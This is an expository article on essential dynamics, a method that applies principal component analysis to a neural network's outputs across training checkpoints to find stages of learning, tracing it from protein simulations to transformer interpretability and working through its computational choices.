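# Essential dynamics: principal components of a neural network's outputs across training

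## What the method does and the terms it needs

Essential dynamics is a method for tracking how a neural network's behaviour changes during training. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over thousands of small steps. Researchers usually track progress by plotting the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The loss curve shows how fast the network is improving, but often not what it is learning at a given moment.

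Papers on the method repeatedly use a small language model with 3,355,016 weights. Its developers trained it for 50,000 steps and saved a copy every ten steps, which gave 5,000 copies. Its loss falls without clear plateaus, even though the network learns several skills during the run. A researcher who suspects a particular skill can write a test for it and find out when it appeared, but changes that nobody thought to test for are much harder to notice.

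Essential dynamics starts from copies of a network saved during training. The researcher runs every copy on the same fixed set of inputs and records each copy's outputs as one list of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these points spread out most, and the researcher plots the points along two or three of those directions, in the order of training, to get a curve. A sharp turn in the curve may mark the end of one period of learning and the start of another, but it is only a hint, because the same analysis also produces regular turns when the data come from a random walk.

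*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under this name for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The name comes from simulations of proteins. The method is also called trajectory PCA, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses both names. A later version of the 2024 paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), changes much of the argument. It keeps the two kinds of network and the division of training into stages, but its main text no longer uses essential dynamics, so the first version is the one to consult on the method.

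Researchers in developmental interpretability hope to understand a finished network by watching its parts form. Stage boundaries, the training steps that separate periods of different learning, would help them choose which saved copies of the network to examine. They borrow an image from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who in 1957 pictured a developing cell as travelling down a landscape whose shape leads all cells of one type through the same stages. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that training follows a similar landscape, with a simple large-scale shape even in much larger models than the ones in their experiments, which were language models with about three million weights and regression networks with about fifty thousand.

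### Checkpoints, outputs and two spaces

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one training step. What the network outputs at a checkpoint depends on its task.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so it is low when the network gives those tokens high probability. The regression networks in the 2024 paper instead predict a number, and their loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct value.

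Weight space is the space of all possible settings of the network's weights. For the small language model, it has 3,355,016 dimensions, and each checkpoint is one point in it.

In the ordinary mathematical sense, function space would cover the network's response to every possible input. Nobody can record all those responses, so essential dynamics uses the outputs on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Here, "function space" always means this finite version. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues recorded 10,000 logits at each checkpoint, so its function space has 10,000 dimensions.

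Two checkpoints are close together in function space if they respond similarly to the chosen inputs. Their weights can still be far apart, because many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. If a network's responses change only on inputs outside the chosen set, its point in function space does not move, so the method does not detect the change.

### Principal component analysis

Ten thousand dimensions are too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the straight line along which a cloud of points varies most, then for the line at right angles to it along which the points vary most, and so on. Each of these directions is a principal component (PC). If $a_t$ is the list of outputs at checkpoint $t$ and $\bar a$ is the average of all the lists, the first principal component is the direction $u$ of length one that makes the following sum as large as possible:

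$$\sum_t \big(u \cdot (a_t - \bar a)\big)^2$$

The term inside the large brackets is the coordinate, or PC score, of checkpoint $t$ along $u$. The explained variance of a component is the share of the total variance that lies along it. In the language model, the first three components had explained variances of 56, 15 and 7 per cent; in a regression network, Hoogland and colleagues found 65, 8 and 5 per cent. In both cases, a plot of the first three components leaves out about a fifth of the variation.

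The leading components span a space called the essential subspace. The checkpoints trace a slightly jagged path through it, and the smoothed path is called the developmental trajectory. A turning point is a time when one PC score stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. The more exact geometry of cusps and vertices is based on the same smoothed curve.

PCA ranks directions only by how much the outputs vary along them, using no information about which answers are correct or which skills matter. This is useful for finding changes that no one anticipated, but a skill that affects few of the recorded outputs may contribute little to the leading components. Hoogland and colleagues also point out that a principal component need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a skill.

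### What the small networks learn

The simplest way to predict the next token is to look only at the current one. A pair of adjacent tokens is a bigram, and a table of bigram frequencies gives the best possible prediction for a network that ignores everything before the current token. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* tokens, so three- and four-grams use slightly more of the preceding text. The language model in the 2024 paper has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words are split. For example, "Linux" becomes "L", "in" and "ux". Much of what looks like learning *n*-grams is therefore learning to complete words. This also requires the network to use the order of the tokens, which it receives through a positional embedding, a set of weights that encodes each position in the text.

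In-context learning is the ability to do better on a new task by using material in the input, without changing the weights. Bigram and *n*-gram statistics, by contrast, are stored in the weights and are the same for every text. In a language model, in-context learning appears as lower loss on tokens later in the text. Hoogland and colleagues measured it by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so a more negative score means the network benefits more from the longer context. One of their sample texts contains the name "Dursley", which the vocabulary splits into three tokens. After in-context learning developed, the network predicted these tokens better once the name had already appeared in the text.

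Induction heads are a known mechanism behind this kind of prediction. An attention head is a component of a transformer that, at each position, gathers information from earlier positions. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. At the second A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in the layer before it, which attends from each position to the token just before and so records at B that A preceded it. The induction head can then find B by that record. The two kinds of head together form the induction circuit, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues had studied in 2022. The language model in the 2024 paper has two layers made of attention heads, the same design as in that earlier work, so the researchers who trained it knew which mechanism to look for and could check whether a proposed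 stage boundary fell near the time the circuit formed.

The regression networks perform an artificial version of in-context learning. For each input sequence, the experimenters draw a hidden vector of four numbers, called the task, and up to eight inputs $x$, each also with four numbers. They compute a value $y$ for each $x$ by multiplying it with the task vector entry by entry, summing the products and adding random noise. The network receives the earlier pairs of $x$ and $y$ and has to predict $y$ for the latest $x$. Since every sequence has a new task, the network cannot store the answer in its weights and has to infer it from the pairs.

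This setting is very different from natural language, but the best possible prediction is known from theory, so an exact comparison is possible. The best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs is zero, because the task vectors average to zero. This prediction has the same role here as bigram statistics do in the language model.

### The local learning coefficient

In their 2024 paper, Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries, which they call milestones, using the local learning coefficient (LLC). They used the shape of the developmental trajectory from essential dynamics to corroborate these boundaries. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and it describes the loss as a function of the network's weights.

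The LLC measures how degenerate the loss is around a given setting of the weights. Roughly, the loss is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave it the same or change it unusually little. A lower LLC means more degeneracy and a simpler model, in the sense that fewer distinctions among the weights affect the result.

Toy losses with three weights give exact values. For

$$L = a\,w_1^2 + b\,w_2^2 + c\,w_3^2$$

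with $a$, $b$ and $c$ positive, the minimum lies at the origin, each squared weight contributes 1/2, and the LLC is 3/2. If two of the squares become fourth powers, as in

$$L = w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4,$$

each fourth power contributes only 1/4 and the LLC falls to 1. A fourth power is flatter near zero than a square, so those two weights can move further before the loss responds. Removing the third weight from the loss altogether, which leaves $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, also gives 1, since an unused weight contributes nothing. The LLC resembles a count of the weights in use, but a weight can count for a fraction of its usual amount.

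In the first example the LLC is 3/2 whatever the sizes of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Making them smaller gives a wider, shallower bowl with the same LLC, so Hoogland and colleagues advise against thinking of the LLC as the broadness of a basin. It describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. In these examples, the volume of the set of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon$ raised to the power of the LLC. If $\epsilon$ becomes a hundred times smaller, the volume becomes a thousand times smaller for the three squares, but only a hundred times smaller when two of the squares are replaced by fourth powers.

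No one can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues had proposed:

$$\hat\lambda(w_0) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w_0)\big)$$

Here $w_0$ is the checkpoint under study, $n$ is the number of data samples, and $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss on those samples with weights $w$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many weight settings $w$ that a random process draws from near $w_0$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the process is biased towards low loss, and the usual choice from theory is $1/\log n$. The estimate is thus $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled weights.

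The process draws a setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w_0\|^2\Big),$$

where the second term, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples near $w_0$. In practice a computer approximates these draws by taking small training steps with random noise added to each. Around a degenerate checkpoint there are many directions in which the weights can wander without much increase in the loss, so the average rise is small and so is the estimate.

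Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, whereas estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took about 200. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints in the middle of training are not at one, and a sampler that starts there could drift towards lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this gap but defend the practice on empirical grounds. With a strong enough pull towards $w_0$, the estimates were stable, and most of the stages identified from them coincided with changes that separate tests of behaviour and internal structure also detected.

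## From protein simulations to neural networks

Essential dynamics, which doesn't require the theory behind the LLC, began in biophysics as a way to pick out the large motions of a protein from many small ones. A protein is a long chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, and many proteins work by bending, opening or closing. In a molecular dynamics simulation, a computer calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats this many times. This produces thousands of coordinates for each time step. A slow bend of the whole molecule is hard to spot in them because every atom is also jittering.

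In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (1993), Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen separated the two kinds of motion by diagonalising a covariance matrix, the same calculation as PCA.

### Lysozyme in vacuum and in water

They studied lysozyme from hen egg white, an enzyme of 129 amino acids with a cleft where it binds the molecules it acts on. They simulated it for one nanosecond in a vacuum. A colleague gave them a second simulation, 900 picoseconds (0.9 nanoseconds) long, in which 5,345 water molecules surrounded the protein. Most of the published results come from this second simulation, which stored the positions of the atoms every 0.05 picoseconds, giving about 18,000 configurations.

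A molecule in a simulation drifts and tumbles as a whole, which changes all its coordinates without changing its shape. Amadei and colleagues therefore moved every configuration so that its centre of mass matched that of the first one, then rotated it until the two fitted as closely as possible. What remained was internal motion. With $x$ as the list of all coordinates at one moment and angle brackets for an average over time, the covariance matrix is

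$$C = \big\langle (x - \langle x\rangle)(x - \langle x\rangle)^{T} \big\rangle.$$

The entry for two coordinates is positive if they tend to be above their averages at the same time, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Diagonalising $C$ gives the principal components. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the average squared displacement along it, and the explained variance of the first $n$ together is

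$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{3N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms.

Amadei and colleagues did this twice for the simulation in water. Using only the alpha carbons, one backbone atom per amino acid, they had 387 coordinates, and 20 directions held 90 per cent of the motion. Using all the atoms, they had 3,792 coordinates, and 35 directions held the same share. When they kept only the alpha-carbon part of the all-atom directions, the first eight matched the first eight from the alpha-carbon analysis.

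Some of these motions looked useful to the enzyme. The first five directions produced large movements around the active site, the part of the cleft where the reaction takes place. Along the first direction, the two amino acids that carry out the reaction stayed rigid while the entrance to the cleft flexed, which might help molecules get in and out. This motion was missing from the vacuum simulation, where most of the movement was in a strand at one end of the chain. So the essential directions depended on the simulation conditions as well as the protein, although the two runs also modeled the forces somewhat differently.

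Amadei and colleagues went further and called the directions they set aside near-constraints, because the protein behaves almost as if it could not move along them. For a selection of directions, they compared the distribution of displacements with a Gaussian (a bell curve) of the same variance. The only directions that departed from the Gaussian were among the first ten. Further down the list, the displacements were narrow and Gaussian.

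The reasoning comes from statistical physics. In a system at equilibrium at temperature $T$, the probability of a configuration is proportional to $e^{-V/kT}$, where $V$ is its potential energy and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If the displacement $s_i$ along a direction is Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ and independent of the others, the energy must contain the term

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{kT}{\lambda_i}\, s_i^2 ,$$

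which is the energy of a spring with stiffness $kT/\lambda_i$. A small variance thus means a stiff spring. For a stiff enough spring, setting $s_i$ to zero changes little, and the equations of motion can be written for the essential subspace alone. Amadei and colleagues left such a reduced simulation to later work. In a follow-up, Amadei, Linssen and colleagues, in *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins*, forced a protein to move along some of its essential directions and reached a wider range of shapes than a comparable ordinary simulation did.

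### Many trials on the same axes

Hoogland and colleagues took the name "essential dynamics" from this work, but they also pointed to neuroscience, where researchers often apply PCA to recordings that change over time. One of their examples is *Optical Imaging of Neuronal Populations During Decision-Making* (2005), by Kevin Briggman, Henry Abarbanel and William Kristan. The three studied how a leech's nervous system determines whether it swims or crawls. They used dyes that respond to voltage, so a camera could follow many neurons at once. They imaged a single ganglion, a cluster of about 400 neurons, and could see at most half of it at a time.

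At any moment the activity of the recorded neurons is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a trial is a curve through that space. The same stimulus sometimes led to swimming and sometimes to crawling. Briggman and colleagues projected the trials together, so all the curves had the same axes and could be compared directly. The curves for the two behaviours began close together, and the time at which they separated showed when the neurons' activity began to differ.

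The interesting result in the leech study is a time, which is closer to what researchers want from a training run than anything in the lysozyme study. Amadei and colleagues wanted to know which directions matter, and the order of the configurations doesn't affect that, since shuffling all 18,000 would leave the covariance matrix unchanged. Hoogland and colleagues also cite a neuroscience source for the geometry of turns in the projected curves, a 2018 doctoral thesis by A. Jimenez Rodriguez on how the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, initiate movement. The protein work supplied the name and a precedent for reducing a complicated trajectory to a few directions, but it gives no reason to think that a sharp turn marks the end of a stage.

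### The first curves for transformers

According to Hoogland and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use trajectory PCA on transformers. It examined whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, and used PCA as one of several measurements on 34 transformers.

Olsson and colleagues ran each checkpoint on the same 10,000 pieces of text and recorded its loss on one token from each, using the same tokens for every checkpoint. This gave a list of 10,000 losses per checkpoint. They then applied a single PCA to the lists from several models and plotted each model's path on the first two components. They trace the idea to earlier work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, and more generally to function spaces in mathematics.

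A loss contains less information than the logits that Hoogland and colleagues later recorded. It depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct token, so two checkpoints that differ only in how they distribute probability among the wrong tokens appear at the same point in Olsson and colleagues' plot. Olsson and colleagues' method also requires the correct tokens, because they are needed to compute the loss.

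Early in training, the paths of all the models with more than one layer turned abruptly. In the same window, induction heads formed, the loss curve had a visible bump, and the advantage of the 500th token over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Olsson and colleagues had chosen the window's boundaries from the rate at which this advantage was changing, not from the PCA plot, so the agreement between the two is informative.

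The one-layer model's trajectory did not turn. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head because it has no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head, and this model developed hardly any in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, in-context learning developed in a one-layer model, and it developed earlier than usual in a two-layer model. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the transition is related to induction heads, although other mechanisms that combine several heads could form at the same time.

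The evidence is much denser for the small models than for the large ones. The small models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, one every 50 steps. The six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights and had only 15 checkpoints each, or 14 for the largest. Most of these checkpoints were spaced by doubling, at 32 steps, 64 steps and so on. The turn occurs between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is a single doubling, so roughly one checkpoint of each full-scale model falls in that window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising when there are only 15 points in time.

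Hoogland and colleagues cite the result at 13 billion weights as a sign that essential dynamics can be scaled up substantially. The result shows that the calculation is feasible for a model of that size and that the path bends at about the expected time. But the corner is drawn through three widely spaced points, which give little information about the shape of the curve between them. In their own small language model, with far more checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues found a smooth, tight bend where Olsson and colleagues' plots have a sharp point. Any interpretation that depends on the exact geometry of the turn must therefore rely on the small models.

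### How far the comparison with proteins holds

A protein at equilibrium keeps returning to the same shapes, so its average configuration is a centre around which it moves. The variance along a direction reflects how strongly forces pull the molecule back. Training, by contrast, starts from random weights and runs once, in one direction. The average of all the checkpoints is just an intermediate point, and the variance along a component mostly reflects how far the outputs travelled.

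The argument about springs therefore fails for a network in training. In lysozyme, low variance along a direction means a stiff constraint, provided that the protein has reached equilibrium along that direction. During training, the outputs could move a short distance along a direction once and stay there, because the network had learned something that affects only a few of the recorded inputs. The variance would be low, but the change would be permanent and perhaps important. Amadei and colleagues had evidence that the directions they discarded held little besides small random fluctuations. The share of variance alone is not evidence that the same is true of the fifth of the variation that a three-component plot of the language model leaves out.

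The protein simulation also had more data relative to its number of coordinates. Amadei and colleagues proved that every near-constraint produces an eigenvalue close to zero, but noted that a shortage of configurations produces zero eigenvalues by itself, since $S$ configurations can give at most $S - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues. They had about 18,000 configurations for 3,792 coordinates. The language model has 5,000 checkpoints for 10,000 logits, so more than half of the directions in its function space must have zero variance, whatever the network learned.

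The contrast is less sharp than the theory suggests, because lysozyme had not fully reached equilibrium either. After 900 picoseconds, it was still out of equilibrium along some of the first ten directions, which matter most. Random diffusion can also produce slow motion of this kind, and *A Kinetic Model for the Internal Motions of Proteins* (Amadei, de Groot and colleagues, 1999) models the collective motions of two small proteins as diffusion between energy wells. A longer simulation gives a protein more time to revisit its shapes, but longer training does not return a network to its earlier states. The nearest substitute is to compare training runs from different random starts, much as Briggman and colleagues compared many trials.

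Hoogland and colleagues raise the possibility that training has a "stably evolving equilibrium" of its own. A checkpoint that is not at a minimum of the loss might still be at a critical point of some other function, where that function's slope is zero. They suggest this to explain why LLC estimates work in the middle of training, but leave it as an open question. If such a function exists, part of the physical argument might carry over to networks.

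The coordinates also differ in kind. A protein's coordinates are positions in space, so each principal component describes a movement that a researcher can draw and compare with other measurements. In *Domain Motions in Bacteriophage T4 Lysozyme*, de Groot, Hayward and colleagues (1998) separately analysed simulations of a viral lysozyme and a collection of its structures from X-ray crystallography. In both analyses, the main motions were movements of the protein's two large domains relative to each other.

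A component of a network's outputs is a pattern of changes across the inputs the researcher chose, so that choice could affect the results considerably. When Olsson and colleagues examined the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, most of the changes during the transition involved repeated text. Some predictions got worse, such as those at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the network now expected it again. A set of inputs with little repetition would give this transition less weight in the PCA, and the turn might shrink or disappear. In the lysozyme study, the leading directions were almost the same for a tenth of the atoms as for all of them. A researcher can similarly check a network's components by repeating the analysis with a different set of inputs.

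Removing the protein's rotations does have a counterpart. Recording outputs instead of weights removes the differences between weight settings that behave identically, without any fitting. If the outputs are logits, one such difference remains. Adding the same number to every logit at a position moves the checkpoint in function space but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. Subtracting the average logit at each position removes this shift. The per-token losses of Olsson and colleagues don't contain it, since they are computed from the probabilities.

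## From saved checkpoints to a curve, step by step

The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the same order, so that any difference between two checkpoints' outputs comes from the weights. The remaining steps are linear algebra, but several choices in them can change the curve.

### The computation

Write $w_t$ for the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $f_{w_t}(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. Joining all the outputs of one checkpoint end to end gives a single long vector:

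$$a_t = \big(f_{w_t}(x_1),\, f_{w_t}(x_2),\, \dots,\, f_{w_t}(x_n)\big)$$

If each output is a list of $m$ numbers, this vector has $s = mn$ entries. The researcher stacks the vectors from all $T$ checkpoints as the rows of a $T \times s$ table. Hoogland and colleagues write them as columns instead, which changes the formulas but not the curve.

The next step is to subtract the average row $\bar a$ from every row. Without it, the leading direction would lean towards the average output, which depends on where the trajectory lies in function space and not on how it changes. Call the centred table $X$. Its singular value decomposition is

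$$X = U \Sigma V^{T}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each a unit vector in function space. The columns of $U$ are also unit vectors, with one entry per checkpoint. $\Sigma$ is zero except for the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the scatter matrix $X^{T}X$, which is the covariance matrix up to a constant factor. The explained variance of component $k$ is $\sigma_k^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

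Projecting checkpoint $t$ onto component $k$ gives its PC score:

$$y_k(t) = (a_t - \bar a)\cdot v_k = \sigma_k\, U_{tk}$$

The decomposition fixes each direction only up to its sign, so a program may return $-v_k$ instead of $v_k$. Two analyses of the same run can therefore produce mirror-image curves, and whether a score rises or falls means nothing by itself. The researcher can also project outputs left out of the PCA, such as a known algorithm's predictions on the same inputs, to see how close the network comes to them.

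Finally, the researcher smooths the scores. A Gaussian kernel replaces each score with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours:

$$\gamma_k(t) = \frac{\sum_j e^{-(t-j)^2/2h^2}\; y_k(j)}{\sum_j e^{-(t-j)^2/2h^2}}$$

Here $t$ and $j$ index the checkpoints in order, and the standard deviation $h$ sets the width of the averaging. The smoothed scores form the developmental trajectory.

### Why inner products are enough

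For each checkpoint of a regression network, Hoogland and colleagues recorded 81,920 numbers. The scatter matrix would then have 81,920 rows and as many columns, or about 6.7 billion entries. A much smaller matrix gives the same curve. It has one row and one column per checkpoint, and each entry is the inner product of two centred checkpoints:

$$G = XX^{T}$$

With 5,000 checkpoints, $G$ has 25 million entries. To see why it is enough, suppose that $g$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with length one and eigenvalue $\lambda$ greater than zero, so that $XX^{T}g = \lambda g$. Multiplying both sides by $X^{T}$ gives

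$$X^{T}X\,(X^{T}g) = \lambda\,(X^{T}g).$$

So $X^{T}g$ is an eigenvector of the large scatter matrix, with the same eigenvalue. Its length is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and dividing by that length gives the principal component $v = X^{T}g/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The PC scores are then

$$Xv = \frac{XX^{T}g}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \sqrt{\lambda}\; g.$$

The scores are the entries of $g$ multiplied by a constant, so the researcher can draw the whole curve from $G$ without computing any direction in function space. The researcher needs the directions only to find out which inputs contribute to a component.

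Another reason is that inner products determine all the distances and angles between the checkpoints, and so the shape of the cloud they form. If Hoogland and colleagues had recorded all 5,000 logits at each of the 10,000 text positions they used for the language model, each checkpoint would have had 50 million entries. The scatter matrix would have been far too large to store, but $G$ would have stayed the same size.

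The shortcut helps only if outputs outnumber checkpoints. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and colleagues stacked the checkpoints of 24 training runs into one table of 52,872 rows, each with 8,192 outputs, so the scatter matrix is smaller than the matrix the shortcut would use.

### Five checkpoints by hand

Suppose a network should output 2 on each of two inputs, A and B. It learns A over the first three checkpoints and B over the last two. The average output is 1.4 on A and 0.6 on B, and the steps above give these scores:

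| Checkpoint | Outputs on A and B | After centring | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1.4, −0.6) | −1.41 | −0.57 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.4, −0.6) | −0.71 | 0.14 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (0.6, 1.4) | 1.41 | −0.57 |

The scatter matrix comes from multiplying and adding the centred values:

$$X^{T}X = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

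A matrix of this symmetrical form has eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. Their eigenvalues are $3.2 + 1.8 = 5.0$ and $3.2 - 1.8 = 1.4$, so PC1 explains 78 per cent of the variance and PC2 22 per cent.

PC1 adds the two outputs, so its score rises steadily as the network learns. PC2 subtracts the output for B from the output for A, so its score rises while the network learns A. It peaks at checkpoint 3, when learning switches from A to B, and then falls. Neither component stands for a single skill, since each combines the outputs for both inputs.

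The small matrix $G$ gives the same answer. Its first row, the inner products of checkpoint 1 with all five checkpoints, is (2.32, 0.92, −0.48, −1.08, −1.68). The PC1 scores are proportional to (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding gives −10, which is 5.0 times the first score, −2. Each of the other rows also gives 5.0 times the corresponding score, so the scores form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5.0.

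If the network had learned A and B together at the same rate, all five points would lie on one straight line, and PC1 would explain all the variance. If it had started on B before finishing A, the corner would be rounder. The turn in this example comes from a change in the direction of learning, but a turn in a real trajectory may have another cause. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that long random walks in many dimensions also project to regular curves.

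### Which outputs to record

Olsson and colleagues recorded losses, and Hoogland and colleagues recorded logits. Losses contain less information than logits and weight the changes differently. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, the same as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Once the probability has reached 0.99, the loss can fall by only another 0.01, however much further the logits move. PCA on losses therefore gives most weight to tokens that start out very improbable and become less so. PCA on logits can also pick up growing confidence in predictions that were already good. Hoogland and colleagues don't compare the two, so it is unclear how much their language-model curve depends on the choice.

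They also recorded less than the general formula allows. The language model produces 5,000 logits at every position, one for each token in its vocabulary, but they kept only one logit from each of 10,000 positions, all in different texts. A single logit is hard to interpret because it can rise while the probability of its token falls, if the other logits rise more. A researcher who wants to remove the shift common to all the logits at a position has to do so before discarding the other 4,999.

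For the regression network, by contrast, they kept all the outputs. Each of the 1,024 input sequences has 16 positions, eight for the inputs $x$ and eight for the values $y$. The network outputs five numbers at each position, or 80 per sequence, but only eight of these are predictions that count towards the loss. The other 72 have no training target, but they still change during training because the network computes them from the same internal activations as the predictions.

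Nine tenths of the coordinates in this function space are thus by-products. They might show internal changes that the predictions don't, but they might also add turns unrelated to the task. Carroll and colleagues kept only the predictions, 16 from each of 512 sequences, so their curves and the 2024 curves for regression networks don't measure quite the same thing.

The scale of the outputs also matters, because the computation never puts the coordinates on a common scale. In the five-checkpoint example, multiplying the outputs on B by ten would make PC1 almost identical to B and raise the variance PC1 explains above 99 per cent. Untrained outputs that varied widely could dominate a trajectory in the same way.

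### Which inputs, and how many

The mix of inputs determines how much each type of behaviour counts in the analysis. If the network in the example had ten inputs, nine that behaved like A and one like B, the variance explained by PC2 would drop from 22 per cent to under 7. The turning point would still be at checkpoint 3, but in a much smaller component.

Carroll and colleagues trained each network on a different number of regression tasks. To compare the networks fairly, they drew all 512 sequences from one task that every training set contained. They also kept the predictions from early in each sequence, when the network had seen few examples. After many examples, most reasonable regression methods give nearly the same answer, so a researcher who recorded only the final prediction in each sequence could miss a change of method.

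Once there are enough inputs, their number matters less than their kind. Each entry of $G$ is a sum over inputs, so dividing it by the number of inputs gives an average. If the inputs are drawn at random, this average converges as the sample grows, and so does the shape of the curve. The scores keep growing, roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so their raw sizes are not comparable between analyses that use different numbers of inputs.

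Carroll and colleagues tested this by repeating the PCA with different numbers of sequences. In the main text, they report that the results are insensitive to the number of sequences if there are at least 16. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they describe the curves at 16 as "already somewhat resembling" those at 512. So 16 sequences, or 256 predictions, seem to be enough for the rough shape, but perhaps not for the exact position of a turn.

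Regression also suits a small sample because all the sequences share one task and differ only in their random inputs and noise, so a few represent the rest fairly well. Text is much more varied, and 16 passages could easily contain no example of a pattern that the language model learns. We therefore cannot infer from the regression result how many passages a language model needs.

### Which checkpoints

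PCA counts every checkpoint equally, so a period with many checkpoints has more influence on the directions. Suppose that, in the five-checkpoint example, the researcher instead saves nine evenly spaced checkpoints while the network learns A, from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and only one afterwards, at (2, 2). PC1 changes from equal weights on A and B to the direction (0.8, 0.6), and its explained variance drops from 78 to 73 per cent. The PC2 score still turns at (2, 0), but it now rises from −0.50 to 0.70 and then falls to −0.90. This makes the curve lopsided, even though the network learned the same things.

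Carroll and colleagues used 2,203 checkpoints from each run of 150,000 steps. They combined a linear set, with one checkpoint every 100 steps, and a logarithmic set, in which each step number is about 1.2 per cent larger than the one before. The formula for the logarithmic set gives about 290 distinct checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps, compared with about ten in the linear set. In the second half of training, the logarithmic set has about 60 and the linear set has 750.

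They then ran the PCA on each set separately, and the results differed noticeably. The curves from the combined set looked much like those from the logarithmic set, even though two thirds of the combined checkpoints were linear. The researchers suggest that different kinds of variation dominate in the linear set alone. The comparison is imperfect because they also changed the smoothing, using a standard deviation of 20 for the combined and logarithmic sets but only 3 for the linear set, where the scores change a lot between early checkpoints. Smoothing affects how the plotted curves look, but not the principal components.

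The 2024 curve for the regression network uses 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints from 500,000 training steps, or one every 100 steps. The first stage of that run, as identified by the LLC, ends at step 1,000, so it contributes about ten checkpoints. Three quarters of the checkpoints come after step 126,000, in the last two stages. The essential subspace therefore mostly reflects late training, and logarithmically spaced checkpoints might have given a different one. For the LLC, which takes much more computation to estimate, Hoogland and colleagues saved a separate set of 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 logarithmically. Late in training, their LLC curve therefore has far fewer points than their PCA curve, which limits how precisely the timing of changes in the two curves can be compared.

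Logarithmic spacing can leave late checkpoints too far apart to show the shape of a bend, as in Olsson and colleagues' plots. Saving more checkpoints around a suspected bend would show its shape, but it would also give that period more weight in the PCA. A researcher can avoid this by computing the principal components from the original checkpoints and then projecting the new ones onto those components.

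### How much to smooth

Smoothing makes a turn shallower and rounder. In the five-checkpoint example, smoothing with a standard deviation of one checkpoint lowers the peak PC2 score from 0.85 to 0.35. The peak stays at checkpoint 3 because the rise and the fall are equally steep.

Smoothing shifts a turn in the curve if one side is steeper than the other. For example, if a score rises linearly and then falls linearly at a third of the rate, smoothing delays the peak by about two thirds of the standard deviation, or about 13 checkpoints when the standard deviation is 20. A researcher who wants to date a stage boundary should also look at the unsmoothed scores, or repeat the smoothing with several widths and check whether the turn moves.

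Hoogland and colleagues increased the kernel's width as training went on. For the language model, the standard deviation grew from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. For the regression network, it grew from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second. They don't give a unit, but it is probably checkpoints. The regression checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so a standard deviation of 15 steps would have left the scores almost unchanged.

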